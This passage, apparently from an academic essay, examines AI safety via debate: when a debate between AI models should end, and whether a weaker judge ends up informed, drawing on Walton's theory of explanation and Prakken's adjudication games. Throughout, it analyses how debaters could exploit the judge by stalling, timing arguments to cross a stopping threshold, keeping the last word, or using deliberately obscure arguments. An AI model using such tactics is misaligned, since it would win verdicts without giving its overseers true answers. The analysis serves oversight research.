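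Irving and colleagues hope debates in ordinary language can narrow in a similar way. In one of their games, the debaters see a photograph of a cat or a dog, and each may show the judge one pixel. Alice says a patch is the cat's green eye. Bob calls it a blade of grass, and Alice replies that grass would leave green at the top or bottom of the patch. They continue until they disagree about the colour of a particular pixel, which Alice can reveal.

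Many questions have no single decisive fact like that pixel. A conclusion may rest on a lot of weak evidence, or the debate may reach its limit on statements before the decisive step. Irving and colleagues therefore want judges to reward a debater who admits ignorance and successfully defends the admission. In a long board game, for instance, Alice might claim that nobody can settle the result within 100 moves. If Bob then fails to win within 100 moves when they play, she has successfully defended her claim. The verdict can then record that the question was too hard for the debate, which a forced choice between two answers would hide.

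### Termination as a design choice

Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, treat the ending of a debate as a design choice. Their termination condition is a set T of dialogues that count as finished. The designer also chooses the permitted arguments and how the debaters are rewarded, and the answer of the debater with the higher reward becomes the outcome. A separate function, τ, measures how far that outcome is from the truth. They call a debate truth-promoting if optimal play always brings this error to zero.

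They point out that a designer can end a debate automatically after N rounds but needs a judge to end it once the debaters have stopped saying anything relevant. Similarly, a program can forbid repeated strings, but someone has to recognise when a debater restates an old point in new words.

A judge who knows little about the subject may be unable to do this. She may not be able to tell whether a strange objection about passport processing is a delaying tactic or the most important fact in the debate. Kovařík and Carey do not analyse the judge's role in detail, but they suggest treating her as shaping the rules, including the termination condition, instead of as another player. Two judges with different ideas of relevance would then produce games with different rules.

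In one simplified model of debate, each debater has N arguments, and every argument truthfully reveals one feature of the world. If the answer depends on no more than N features, either debater can reveal them all, so the judge ends up with the right answer. But if it depends on N + 1 features, just one more than the limit on arguments, the judge's error can be as large as the scale allows.

Some debates in their model never settle. Suppose the question is whether an odd number of switches are on. If each switch is equally likely to be on or off, the judge stays at 50% until the debaters have revealed the last one. If she expects nearly all the switches to be off, she is very confident from the start, and each time the debaters reveal a switch that is on, she becomes equally confident of the opposite answer. A rule that stopped at 90% confidence could end this second debate at almost any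 point, with either answer.

A debater may also stall by raising unlikely problems. The honest side needs a round or more to answer each one, and the judge may run out of patience and fall back on her first impression.

A debate can safely stop early if the arguments are independent pieces of evidence, each debater uses the strongest first, and the trailing debater can no longer catch up. Kovařík and Carey measure the judge's belief in log-odds, the logarithm of the odds she gives an answer, so that the effects of independent arguments add up. If she favours A by 3 units, three rounds remain and B's latest argument was worth 0.8, then each of B's remaining arguments is worth at most 0.8. B can recover at most 2.4, so ending the debate does not change the winner. The judge's present confidence alone does not limit how far B's remaining arguments could move her.

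### Stopping when opinions settle

Most of the adaptive rules published in 2025 and 2026 are for multi-agent debate, a related method where several AI models answer a question, read one another's answers and revise their own. The designers usually want a better answer with less computation, rather than a way for a weak judge to supervise a stronger system. The models are also free to agree, unlike debaters with assigned sides.

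Bilgin, Sami and Licato (2026), in *Stance Entropy and Judge Evaluation in Multi-Agent Debates*, test the rule that comes closest to requiring a stable verdict. If the agents disagree after the first round, an AI judge scores each agent's argument for qualities such as factual grounding and its handling of counterarguments. The agents revise their arguments, and the judge scores them again. If the same answer leads both times, the debate ends with that answer. Otherwise, the system uses the agents' majority answer from the first two rounds. The rule therefore affects which answer is chosen more than how long the debate lasts. Bilgin and colleagues hypothesise that a repeated result shows both a stable judge and correct reasoning, but a judge with a fixed bias would also favour the same answer twice.

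They also propose a stopping rule that needs no judge, based on entropy, a measure of how widely the agents' answers are spread. The debate stops when the entropy falls below a threshold that rises with the number of agents. On a question with four options, three agents who split two to one have an entropy of 0.92 bits, above their threshold of about 0.69, so they continue. Seven agents have a threshold of about 1.25 bits, so by the same formula a split of four to three, at 0.99 bits, would end their debate.

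Hu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection*, study a panel of AI judges that debate one another. After each round, the researchers estimate how the number of correct judges is distributed across a set of questions. They stop the debate when the largest gap between successive cumulative distributions stays below 0.05 for two consecutive rounds. One reason to require two rounds is that the gap can drop temporarily. In one of their tests, it had fallen below 0.05 by round three, rose again, and settled only from round six.

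The experimenters can count correct judges only if they already know the answers. They can use the rule to find how many rounds a benchmark needs, but a single judge cannot use it, as described, to tell whether her verdict on a new question has settled. On one benchmark, the panels tended to end up with all seven judges correct or none, so a settled panel could be unanimously wrong.

*Multi-Agent Collaborative Intelligence* (Chang and Chang, 2025) ends a debate when overall uncertainty and disagreement between the agents have both stopped falling for several rounds and the cited evidence passes a quality test. As progress slows, its controller also tells the agents to challenge less and build on points of agreement, so some of the agreement before the debate ends may come from that instruction.

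*Sequential Consensus for Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (Morandi, 2026) borrows a statistical test for deciding when a sample is large enough. After each round, an AI judge scores the agents' agreement from 0 to 1, and the program adds up the evidence that they have converged. The debate stops when the total passes 2.94 in either direction, a limit that corresponds to target error rates of 5%. If the total never passes that limit, the debate stops after eight rounds. With the settings in the paper's worked example, a first score of 0.85 contributes 4.71 and ends the debate at once. On one set of multiple-choice questions, the score could not distinguish correct agreement from incorrect agreement.

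Hu, Wan and colleagues (2026) object in *Meta-Moderator* that such systems rely on hand-chosen signals and thresholds. They instead train a moderator that reads the latest answers, decides whether to continue, and gives the final answer when it stops the debate. The moderator is rewarded in part for stopping when at least one debater has the correct answer. This reward would not carry over easily to debates between a correct and an incorrect answer, because the correct answer is present from the opening turn and the reward would always favour stopping.

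### One debate, several endings

Suppose two debaters argue for A and B, submitting their statements at the same time in each round. The judge's probabilities for A after each of the four rounds are 0.50, 0.70, 0.92 and 0.60. The probability falls in round four because B's debater answers a strong argument that A's debater introduced in round three. The table applies simplified versions of the rules, with a cap of four rounds where a rule needs one.

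| Rule | Ends after | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed limit of three rounds | Round 3 | A, at 0.92 |
| Fixed limit of four rounds | Round 4 | A, at 0.60 |
| Stop once either answer reaches 0.90 | Round 3 | A, at 0.92 |
| Stop when the same answer leads twice running | Round 3 | A, at 0.92 |
| Stop when the probability moves by less than 0.05 twice running | Round 4, at the cap | A, at 0.60, not settled |
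| Judge stops when another round seems not worth its cost | Depends on her forecast | A, at 0.92 if she stops after round 3 |
| A debater resigns | Not after round 3 if B knows the reply | A, at 0.60 if both continue to the cap |
| Narrow to a checkable step | When they reach the step | Whichever side the check supports |

Every rule that relies on the judge's probabilities picks A, but the logarithmic score would give A's debater −0.12 at a probability of 0.92 and −0.74 at 0.60. Another fall as large as the last would put B ahead. The two stability rules also disagree, because A is still the favourite while the judge's confidence is changing more than at any earlier point.

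The judge who loses points for each round might well continue when her confidence is 0.92. Suppose she sees a one-in-five chance that the next round will lower it to 0.60 and a four-in-five chance that it will remove all doubt. These possibilities average 0.92, so they are consistent with her present belief. Another round would raise her expected score from −0.40 to −0.19, a gain of about four times the penalty. But if it doesn't occur to her that B might have an answer, she will stop. A rule requiring another round after the first, or after she changes her preferred answer, would not help here, because neither condition applies at round three.

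The threshold also rewards A for good timing. A makes its weaker point first, which takes the judge to 0.70, and its strong argument then takes her to 0.92, so the debate ends before B can reply. If A had saved the same weaker point for round three, the strong argument would have moved her only from 0.50 to 0.83 in round two, assuming the effects of the arguments add up in log-odds. B could then have replied in round three, and the judge would have reached 0.60 without ever passing 0.90.

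A known final round offers a similar advantage, because nobody can answer what a debater says in it. Kovařík and Carey suggest measuring how much debaters gain from speaking last, and note that a designer can randomise the order or make turns simultaneous. Simultaneous turns treat both sides alike but still leave the last arguments unanswered. Under a threshold rule, a debater can end the debate by moving the judge's probability past the threshold, which is easier if the debater can see the judge's probabilities. Requiring a probability of 0.90 in two consecutive rounds would give B time to reply in this example.

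### What each protocol leaves open

Most of these protocols specify when the debate ends and how to choose the winner, but their designers can usually only hope that the debaters and the judge will behave in ways that make the right answer win. Experimenters can test this on questions whose answers they know, but nobody needs debate for those questions. Kovařík and Carey include success in their definitions, through τ, but calculating τ also requires knowing the true answer. None of the rules requires the judge to understand the reasons for the winning answer, as Walton's transfer condition would.

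| Ending | Termination rule | Success condition | Outcome rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed limit | The last permitted turn is over | The correct answer wins; the limit does not ensure it | The judge's choice or share of votes |
| Judge calls a halt | She chooses not to continue | She gives the correct answer a high probability; only experimenters can score this | Her final probabilities |
| Resignation | A debater sees no way to change her mind | The honest side wins, if lying is harder than refuting a lie | The other debater wins |
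| Narrowing | One checkable step remains | A false claim loses, if the debaters play well and the check is reliable | The result of the check |
| Confidence threshold | One answer reaches a set probability | The correct answer wins; high confidence stands in for evidence of this | The answer that reached the threshold |
| Stability | The chosen signal stops changing, or a cap applies | The correct answer wins; stability stands in for evidence of this | The leading answer, or a fallback vote |

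## The view that the judge is an explainee

Under any of these rules, a debate can end while the judge still does not understand why the winning answer is right. On one view, such a debate has ended too early. The judge needs the debate because she lacks understanding that the debaters have, so it should go on until she understands the reasons for one of the answers. Walton's transfer condition would then be the success condition for debate as well as explanation.

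### The likeness

The judge in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* had not read the story being debated, and because it was fiction, she could not rely on general knowledge. In 91% of the debates, her opening probabilities lay between 45% and 55%. She depended on the debaters for almost everything she learned, much as Bob depends on Arlene.

The debaters also have to fit their explanations to the judge. Walton distinguishes three kinds of explanation that computer systems give. A trace explanation lists the inferences the system made, a strategic explanation describes the plan behind them, and a deep explanation takes account of what the user already knows. Walton thinks deep explanation comes closest to the purpose of explaining. A debater who needs the judge's vote gains little from a trace she cannot follow, so it has a reason to work out what she takes for granted and start from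 there. If the protocol lets her ask questions, she can tell the debater what she doesn't understand.

Irving and colleagues sometimes describe debate as explaining things to the judge. They write that two powerful agents "explain things to a human", and they compare debate to legal argument, where experts explain details to juries who know nothing about the field. They hope that when both debaters play as well as possible, being convincing will mean revealing "subtle arguments or counterpoints rather than misleading salesmanship". In their design, each debater chooses its own answer and both may choose the same one, so neither has to start from a false answer. They also say that people may not want answers that nobody can explain, even from a more capable system, because a system that gives such answers may be less trustworthy.

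The comparison with a court also shows that explanation can have a place in a contest. Walton's expert witness explains her finding to a jury even though one side has usually called her to help it win.

### The eleven conditions applied to debate

| Condition | In a debate | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Precondition | Each debater wants to win, though the designers want a true answer | Unmet |
| Question | "Why did she do it?" presumes that she did it; "Where should I go on vacation?" presumes neither answer | Depends on the protocol |
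| Presumption | The debaters dispute the answer | Unmet |
| Explainer's understanding | The debaters may have read a hidden text, or may know no more than the judge | Depends on the protocol |
| Explainee's lack | The method assumes a judge who knows less than the debaters | Met, if the method is used as intended |
| Empathy | The debaters may see the judge's questions and probabilities, or nothing about her | Depends on the protocol |
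| Clear language | Obscure arguments may lose votes, but the rules may not forbid them | Depends on the protocol |
| Inference | Each debater supplies reasoning, but it ends in a disputed answer | Met in form only |
| Premise understanding | The judge can ask about a premise only if the protocol lets her speak | Depends on the protocol |
| Inference understanding | The same is true of each step | Depends on the protocol |
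| Transfer | The judge may come to understand, but she can rule without doing so | Depends on the protocol |

Two experiments show that the protocol affects how well debaters can adapt to the judge. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, the debaters see the judge's probabilities and can answer her questions. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, the human judges read a finished debate, with at most 100 words per turn, and cannot ask questions. The debaters in this second experiment are two copies of one AI model with no privileged access to the answer, so the researchers rely on the model being more capable than its judges. The researchers recorded what each judge believed beforehand but did not tell the debaters. A judge who starts with a false belief about the whole subject therefore gets no argument written for her, and the debaters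 can meet Walton's empathy condition only for an imagined typical reader.

*AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) uses subjective questions, to which neither the judge nor the debaters know a right answer. It is not clear that anyone in such a debate has special understanding to transfer.

Outside experiments, the debaters may also need to find out what the judge is asking, as may someone asked to explain why Adam ate the apple. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* told its judges to look for the answer that the question's writer had marked as correct. A real user's question has no marked answer, and the right reading of an ambiguous question may depend on the user's situation and reasons for asking. The paper suggests that debaters would have to know these things, infer them or ask the user, perhaps before committing to an answer.

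A judge can also meet one of the two conditions on understanding without meeting the other. Irving and colleagues imagine a dispute over a mathematical proof that narrows to a single step. The debaters agree that the free functor is the left adjoint of a forgetful functor, that forgetful functors are unique and that left adjoints are unique. They disagree about whether the free functor is therefore unique. A judge who doesn't know what a functor is could see that the conclusion follows. She would understand the inference but not its premises, so the explanation would have failed by Walton's conditions, even though her ruling would be correct.

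Debate plainly fails two conditions, and the precondition is the easier one to defend. Walton requires the type of dialogue to have a collective goal, not the participants to be unselfish. Even persuasion dialogue has a collective goal, although each side tries to win. But in a debate, the goal of finding the truth belongs mainly to the designers. The debaters' reward depends on the verdict, whether or not the verdict is true.

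Because the debaters are rivals, they may also use empathy to win rather than to explain. Walton's examples of imagining how someone else thinks include a chess player anticipating an opponent and a defence lawyer anticipating the prosecution. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* describes one of its judges as vindictive and inclined toward vigilante justice. A debater who knew this could choose words she would understand, or appeal to her wish for revenge.

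The table has no row for one further failure, because all eleven conditions assume one explainer and one explainee. In the *CMNA12 proceedings*, Letia and Groza observe that explanation starts from unequal roles, since the explainer understands more, while argument starts from equal ones. A debate combines both arrangements. The debaters are equals, but the judge understands less than they do and has to learn from two parties who contradict each other.

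The remaining condition is presumption. Failing it damages the view most, because this condition determines whether the debaters are explaining at all. By Walton's test, anyone who gives reasons for a statement still in doubt is arguing for it rather than explaining it.

### Changing the explanandum

The best reply is to accept that the answer cannot be the explanandum and choose another. The judge and both debaters may agree on the wording of a passage, or that one step follows from another, and the judge can still ask why the passage says that or why the step follows. In the New York experiment behind *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, the software highlighted verified quotations in yellow, so the judge knew that the words were in the story. Nobody had to argue that they were, but she might still need someone to explain their role in it.

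The explanation is then part of an argument. Zaninello, Bodlović and colleagues (2025) note in *I understand, but* that an explanation can be a local move in a wider argument, as when someone explains why she doubts her opponent's claim.

The same sentence can both explain and argue. In Letia and Groza's example, John always drives at high speed. This explains why he has had so many fines, a fact everyone accepts, and it is also evidence that he loves speed, which someone may doubt. A debater can therefore use the same words to explain an agreed fact and to support its own answer.

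Not every formal system allows an explanation to begin inside an argument. Arioua and Croitoru define a shift between two dialogue systems by listing the states from which players may leave the first and the states in which they may enter the second. They fill in these lists only for a shift from explanation to argument. The argument system has no exits (S_ARG = ∅) and the explanation system has no entrances (R_ECE = ∅), so players return to the explanation only when the argument is over. A debate judge needs the opposite shift, from argument to explanation. Arioua and Croitoru's general definition would permit this, but someone would have to specify the states. Bex and Walton avoid the problem by putting both kinds of move under one set of rules.

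### A debate with two explanations in it

Suppose a judge has to decide whether Ines, a lighthouse keeper in a story, meant to wreck a ship. Debater A argues that she did, and debater B argues that she didn't. Bex and Walton's system is for two players, so the table applies the system's rules to the speaker and the person addressed in each move.

| Move | Label | Why the rules allow it |
|---|---|---|
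| 1. A claims that Ines meant to wreck the ship | Arguing: claim | Anyone may make a claim consistent with their other commitments |
| 2. B claims that she did not | Arguing: claim | As for move 1 |
| 3. A gives as a reason that she put out the lamp as the ship approached, and quotes the line | Arguing: argue | A is committed to the claim and the judge is not |
| 4. The judge and B grant that she put out the lamp | Arguing: concede | A is already committed to it |
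| 5. The judge asks A why Ines put it out | Explaining: request | Both are committed to the lamp going out, and the judge cannot explain it |
| 6. A answers that the captain had left her brother to drown, and she wanted revenge | Explaining: explain | A has an explanation and the judge has none |
| 7. The judge says that she understands | Explaining: positive response | A response must follow an explanation |
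| 8. The judge asks B why Ines put it out | Explaining: request | Both are committed to the lamp going out |
| 9. B answers that the lamp was smoking, and she had to trim the wick before relighting it | Explaining: explain | B has an explanation of an agreed fact |
| 10. The judge says that she understands | Explaining: positive response | As for move 7 |
| 11. A claims that Ines knew who the captain was | Arguing: claim | As for move 1 |
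| 12. The judge asks for a reason to believe it | Arguing: challenge | A has just claimed it and the judge is not committed to it |
| 13. A gives as a reason that a letter that morning had named him, and quotes the line | Arguing: argue | This answers the challenge |
| 14. The judge grants that the letter came | Arguing: concede | A is committed to it |
| 15. B argues that Ines did not know, since the story never shows her opening the letter | Arguing: argue against | A is committed to the claim and B is not |

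The first explanatory episode runs from move 5 to move 7 and the second from move 8 to move 10. Each can meet Walton's four success conditions. The debater gives a chain of reasoning that concludes that the lamp went out, the judge follows every premise and step, and she now has an account of something that had puzzled her. But the dispute from moves 1 and 2 is still open. By the end of the debate, the judge has conceded that the lamp went out and that the letter came, but she has conceded nothing about what Ines intended.

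The judge has also said that she understands two accounts that cannot both give the real reason. Her commitments are still consistent, because saying that she understands an explanation does not commit her to it. The reply depends on this separation of understanding from acceptance. If understanding implied acceptance, she could not hear out A's explanation without taking A's side.

The rules fit two rival explainers less well at moves 8 and 9. After move 7, the judge already has A's explanation, and both moves would be illegal if the system recorded that explanation in her knowledge base. Arioua and Croitoru have a stricter rule, under which the explainee may not ask for an explanation if she "has already acquired one". They want to prevent redundant requests, and a second request to a single cooperative explainer usually would be redundant. In a debate, the same rule would stop the judge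 from asking for one side's explanation once she had understood the other's.

Move 11 exposes another gap. A's explanation assumed that Ines knew who the captain was, but the judge may challenge only a statement that someone has claimed or argued for. Because the assumption is only part of an explanation, the judge can't challenge it until A claims it, even though it is the weakest part of A's story. A shift to examination dialogue would let the judge question it earlier.

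### Understanding both sides

At move 10, the judge may understand both explanations fully and still not know who is right. In Zaninello and colleagues' scheme for classifying an explainee's reactions, her position is "I understand. However...", which differs from a plain "I understand" in that the listener has followed the explanation but goes on to challenge it. In their example, someone understands that lung cancer would explain a cough but asks whether another diagnosis is still possible. The challenges in their scheme include whether a hypothesis is the best available and how far it is ahead of the second-best. A judge choosing between two debaters has to answer those questions, and she may be unable to answer them even if she understands both hypotheses.

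A defender of the view might say that the judge has not understood why Ines put out the lamp, only why she might have. This again raises the question of whether Walton's conditions require an explanation to be true. If they do not, both episodes have succeeded, and the judge cannot use the criterion to choose between the two sides. If they do, at most one episode has succeeded, but the judge would have to know which account was true to tell which episode that was, and she would then not need the criterion to decide the debate. This problem is easy to overlook when there is only one explainer, because nobody is offering a second account that feels just as clear.

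Requiring the judge to understand the reasons for only one answer would be worse. In the vacation debate, she would end the debate at the passport objection, before Bob could respond to it.

Another possible repair is to change the explanandum again, to why the evidence supports A's account rather than B's. Zaninello and colleagues call this a contrastive request. But the question presumes that the evidence does support A's account, which the judge cannot accept until she has made up her mind. The answer might help her understand her verdict afterwards, but she cannot use it to decide when she is ready to give one.

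Understanding does help her to reject some accounts. If B had said that Ines put out the lamp to guide the ship into harbour, the judge would probably have replied that she did not understand, and B would have had to repair the story or accept a weaker case. A false account can win only if it makes sense to her, but many false accounts make sense.

The New York experiment gives some idea of how often judges err because they don't understand the debate. The researchers labelled the errors in about two dozen human debates that had ended in a wrong verdict, and a debate could have several labels. They marked only 4% as difficult to follow even for an attentive judge. In 38%, the judge had missed a clear argument from the honest debater, and waiting until she understood it might have prevented some of those wrong verdicts. In 46%, the honest debater had failed to present important evidence when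 it was needed, so a judge could understand the whole debate and still rule for the wrong side.

The view therefore holds only in a weaker form. A judge can use Walton's conditions to check whether an explanatory episode has succeeded, and if she rules while one side's account still makes no sense to her, she may be rejecting it only because she has not followed it. But she can't use them to check whether the debate has succeeded, because both sides can meet them. They describe part of what it takes to be an informed judge, and an informed judge may still be far from satisfied. After move 15, the judge in the lighthouse debate can work out that A's story fails if the letter stayed sealed, and that B's is in doubt if a neighbour saw Ines reading it. She needs no clearer explanation from either debater, but she still doesn't know whether Ines opened the letter.

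## The view that debate is persuasion before a third party

The lighthouse judge understood both accounts of why Ines put out the lamp and still had no verdict. On a second view, this is unsurprising, because she was hearing a dispute, which ends when someone wins, and the debate was not set up to explain anything to her. Complaining that she doesn't understand the reasons for the winning answer would be like complaining that two people who agreed on the price of a car learned nothing about engines. Walton warns in *Informal Logic* that people who overlook a shift from one type of dialogue to another can misread the arguments. A critic who judges a debate by the standards of explanation may be making a similar mistake.

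### How a persuasion dialogue ends

The two sides in a persuasion dialogue can end it themselves. In systems Prakken calls pure persuasion, the parties' points of view and commitments fully determine the outcome. Let t be the disputed claim and C(a) the commitment store of participant a at the end of the dialogue.

- A proponent of t wins if and only if t ∈ C(a) for every proponent and opponent a.
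- An opponent of t wins if and only if t ∉ C(a) for every proponent and opponent a.

In a two-party dialogue, the proponent wins when the opponent concedes the claim, and the opponent wins when the proponent retracts it. Either event ends the dialogue.

If neither happens, nobody wins. Walton and Krabbe's formal system for persuasion stops after a set number of turns, and both sides may still hold their original claims at that point. Ending without a winner is normal in Gordon's Pleadings Game, which models the early stage of a civil lawsuit. The game produces a list of the issues still in dispute, and a court has to decide the case if there are any.

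AI debaters usually cannot end a debate between themselves. If their instructions forbid them to concede, A remains committed to its answer until the last turn and B never commits to it, so neither would ever win under the rules for pure persuasion. Irving and colleagues allow a debater to resign, but a debater who does so has only given up on persuading the judge and need not agree with its opponent.

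Prakken calls systems "conflict resolution" when the parties' commitments do not fully determine the outcome. His example is a criminal trial, where the court can convict a suspect who maintains his innocence to the end. On the second view, an AI debate is a dialogue of this kind, and the judge's role is to decide it.

### Debate in Walton's classification

Walton's own classification supports the second view. *Types of Dialogue, Dialectical Relevance and Textual Congruity* (Walton and Macagno, 2007) reproduces a table in which Walton and Krabbe list debate as a mixed type of dialogue that combines persuasion with the quarrel. Debate starts from a conflict of views in front of a third party, and its main goal is "accommodating conflicting points of view". The participants aim to "persuade or influence each other and a third party". Accommodating a conflict is easier than resolving it, since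 both sides can keep their opinions.

AI debaters have only half of that aim, because neither gains by persuading the other. They are closer to the debaters Walton described in 1993, whose real goal is to persuade an audience or referee "by arguments that can be persuasive without necessarily being very rational". In *Informal Logic*, he says the basic purpose of debate is "to win a verbal victory against your opponent, by impressing the audience".

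These descriptions show that debate is not explanation, but they are a problem for anyone who wants to rely on a debate's verdict. If the purpose of a debate is to impress the judge, it succeeds even when a false answer impresses her. Walton thinks debate is better than a quarrel, partly because the person who decides is not the target of any personal attacks. He also says that a good debate should come close to a critical discussion, his term for a persuasion dialogue conducted by reasoned argument. But he leaves the quality of the ruling to each institution's rules, which vary. For instance, Walton and Macagno say that a university debate may forbid personal attacks that a political debate allows.

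Defenders of the second view must therefore explain what makes a ruling good, as courts have had to do.

### Adding an adjudicator

In *A Formal Model of Adjudication Dialogues*, Prakken (2008) observes that the parties to a lawsuit have to persuade the judge rather than each other. He therefore adds the judge to a two-party persuasion game as a third player with moves of her own.

The game tracks who is winning by marking each move as *in* or *out*. A move is in if the other side has conceded it or if every reply attacking it is out, so a move that nobody has answered is in. A move is out if at least one reply attacking it is in. The plaintiff is currently winning if the opening claim is in, and otherwise the defendant is.

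In the argumentation phase, the parties make claims, dispute them and give arguments. After each party's turn, the judge can rule a move illegal, decide who has to produce evidence on a disputed point, or end the phase. If she lets it continue, the party currently losing speaks next. In the decision phase, the parties are silent and only the judge argues. She can reject a premise, object that an argument would not support its conclusion even if nobody had answered it, or rank one argument above another.

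Prakken's main example is a claim for 500 euros under a sales contract that the defendant denies signing. The judge decides that the plaintiff must prove that the defendant signed. The plaintiff produces three known signatures of the defendant that resemble the one on the contract. The defendant produces one that does not, and also pleads insanity at the time of the agreement, supported by a court document. The plaintiff has a lab report showing that this document is forged, but the judge excludes the report because it arrived too late. The plaintiff then argues that he could not have known about the insanity, because the defendant looked normal throughout the negotiations.

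The judge ends the argumentation phase there and rules for the defendant. She accepts that the signature is genuine, but finds that looking normal does not show that the plaintiff could not have known, because he could have checked the court's register.

The ruling follows the rules, but if the lab report was right, it rests on a forged document, and the plaintiff would presumably have found nothing in the register. A limit on turns can also lead to a wrong ruling that follows the rules in an AI debate, because a debater may find the decisive passage only after its last turn.

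The judge also came up with the argument about the register herself, when the plaintiff could no longer reply that, say, the register was closed to the public. This may be acceptable in a court, where the judge is an expert on the law. But in an AI debate, the judge is less capable than either debater, so an argument she thinks of after they have finished is probably the one that most needs an answer.

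### Burdens and standards of proof

Prakken's game has three burdens of proof. The burden of production determines who has to offer evidence on a disputed point, and the judge assigns it by an explicit move. The burden of persuasion determines who loses the point if the evidence is balanced, and the judge settles it between the two phases. Nobody assigns the tactical burden, which falls on whichever party would lose if the dispute ended now.

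A standard of proof is how strong a case must be to meet a burden. As *A Logical Analysis of Burdens of Proof* explains, a "scintilla of evidence" may be enough for the burden of production. The burden of persuasion requires proof beyond reasonable doubt in criminal cases and proof that the claim is more probable than not in civil cases. If p is the judge's probability that the claim is true, then under the civil standard she finds for the party with the burden if p > 0.5, and against that party otherwise.

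Prakken's game compares arguments instead of probabilities. One argument defeats another if it attacks the other and is not weaker. Two conflicting arguments therefore defeat each other if they are equally strong, or if nobody knows which is stronger. An argument *strictly* defeats another if it defeats the other and is not defeated in return. The party with the burden proves a claim if it has an argument for it and can strictly defeat every counterargument, including those to its replies, until the other side has none left.

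The lighthouse debate shows how this standard works. Four arguments matter:

- **Revenge (A):** Ines put out the lamp to avenge her brother, so she meant to wreck the ship.
- **Smoking lamp (B):** She put it out to trim the wick, so she did not mean to wreck the ship.
- **Unopened letter (B):** The story never shows her opening the letter, so she did not know who the captain was. This attacks an assumption of the revenge argument.
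- **Named captain (A):** The letter that arrived that morning named the captain, so she did know.

The judge has to compare the two arguments about the letter, and then the two about the motive. The table shows who wins.

| Stronger argument about the letter | Stronger argument about the motive | Winner if A has the burden | Winner if B has the burden |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's | A's | A | A |
| A's | She cannot tell | B | A |
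| She cannot tell | A's | B | A |
| She cannot tell | She cannot tell | B | A |
| B's on at least one of the two | Any ranking of the other | B | B |

In the three middle rows, the party with the burden of proof loses. The judge can therefore rule without being satisfied, and Walton's conditions for explanation could not help her do that. She may still suspect that Ines opened the letter, but if A had to prove it and the judge cannot say that A's argument is stronger, she finds for B.

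The same rule gives B a reason to confuse the judge. If A has the burden, B needs only one comparison that she cannot make, and an obscure argument may work as well as a good one. In training, a debater rewarded for winning could learn to produce such arguments. Giving B the burden instead would give A the same incentive.

It is also unclear who should bear the burden of proof. When Alice solves a mathematics problem and Bob criticises her solution, as in Kenton and colleagues' experiment, it seems natural to make Alice prove that her answer is right. When two debaters defend rival answers to a question about a story, neither deserves the benefit of the doubt more than the other. The judge may then have to choose whichever answer seems more probable, as she is already supposed to do in most debate protocols.

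A standard of proof is an outcome rule, so it does not determine when the judge should stop listening. Suppose a designer sets the standard at 0.95 and the judge's confidence in the claim has reached 0.92. If 0.95 were a threshold for termination, the debate would continue. As a standard of proof, it means only that the claim would fail if the debate ended now. Prakken's judge can end the argumentation phase after any party's turn, and she is required to do so only when the current winner can no longer lose, for instance because the defendant has conceded the main claim.

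### A novice and two experts

In ordinary life, people also have to choose between experts they cannot fully follow. In *Experts* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman asks how a novice can reasonably decide which of two disagreeing experts to believe. He assumes that the novice cannot become an expert before she has to decide, perhaps because she lacks the time or ability, and that she has no opinions about the subject that she trusts enough to use. A scientist assessing a colleague is better off because he can compare the colleague's claims with what he already believes.

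Goldman compares the novice to a juror who hears two eyewitnesses contradict each other. The juror did not see the crime, but she may be able to find out whether each witness was there and how good their eyesight is. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence a novice can use to judge experts: the arguments they give, whether other experts agree with them, what qualified people think of their expertise, their interests and biases, and their track records.

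Most of this evidence is of little use to a judge when the debaters are two copies of the same AI model. The copies have the same training and past record, and each has the same interest in winning. She could ask a third copy, but its agreement would hardly be independent. According to *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, a novice can either assess the issue herself or assess the reliability of the people testifying. Goldman and his successors chose the second because experts know so much more about the issue than the novice does, but a judge who hears two copies largely has to assess the issue herself.

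The judge may still learn something from arguments she only partly understands. Goldman suggests that a novice can sometimes see which expert is doing better, even if she cannot check their claims, and that doing better is a plausible sign of greater expertise. Prakken's running score shows how little she might need to follow. Suppose A makes a claim about an enzyme, B raises an objection, A answers it and B says nothing more. A's answer is in, so B's objection is out and A's claim is in. The judge can work this out without knowing any chemistry, as long as she can tell which statement replies to which.

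This method can easily mislead her because the score counts every reply as successful until someone answers it, so a debater can improve its position by having the last word. Prakken acknowledges that a party in his framework can avoid losing by continuing to challenge the other side's premises. He suggests letting a third party reverse the burden of proof, so that the challenger has to argue against the premise. But that helps only if the third party can recognise stalling, and a novice judge may mistake a confident change of subject for an answer.

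A further problem arises when the debaters are copies. Goldman infers from an expert's better performance that the expert probably knows more, and so is more likely to be right. But two copies with access to the same material know the same things, so a better performance shows only that one answer was easier to defend on this occasion. The judge then has to assume that true answers are generally easier to defend, which is close to the claim about lies and refutations that Irving and colleagues said experiments would have to settle. Using copies prevents the truth from losing just because a weaker expert defended it, but it also makes the judge's inference depend entirely on that assumption.

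### Convinced for the wrong reasons

The main objection to the second view is that a standard of proof determines which ruling the judge may give, but not whether she applied the standard to good reasons. Suppose two judges rank A's argument about the letter above B's, one because she noticed an earlier scene in which Ines opens her post as soon as the boat brings it, and the other because she thinks A sounds more confident. They apply the same standard under the same burden and reach the same verdict, but only the first judge is informed.

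Prakken's example shows how little a ruling may reveal about this. In his formal version of the 500-euro case, the judge ranks the plaintiff's evidence about the signature above the defendant's, and the reason she gives is that the plaintiff's argument convinced her. That reason records only her satisfaction. Her remark about the register, by contrast, gives a reason that someone could dispute. She is silent on everything else, and any argument she does not attack counts as valid. The record would therefore be the same whether she had checked an argument carefully or overlooked it.

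A defender of this view could require more of the judge. Prakken discusses an extension in which the parties argue about who has the burden of proof, and the judge decides that question on the arguments, as she would any other. He also notes that legal rules may allow an appeal, which starts a new dialogue. Both changes would make some bad rulings easier to detect. But a judge can copy a reason from the winning side without understanding it, and an appeal court would then find a good reason on the record.

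The objection is less damaging in a court than in an AI debate. Prakken takes from legal theory the idea of procedural justice, that the quality of a decision depends on how the court reached it as well as on its content. A litigant who had a fair hearing has received something of value even if the verdict was mistaken. The purpose of AI debate gives a debater no claim to a fair hearing. The designers want fair rules because they hope these will produce true answers.

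### Resolving or clarifying

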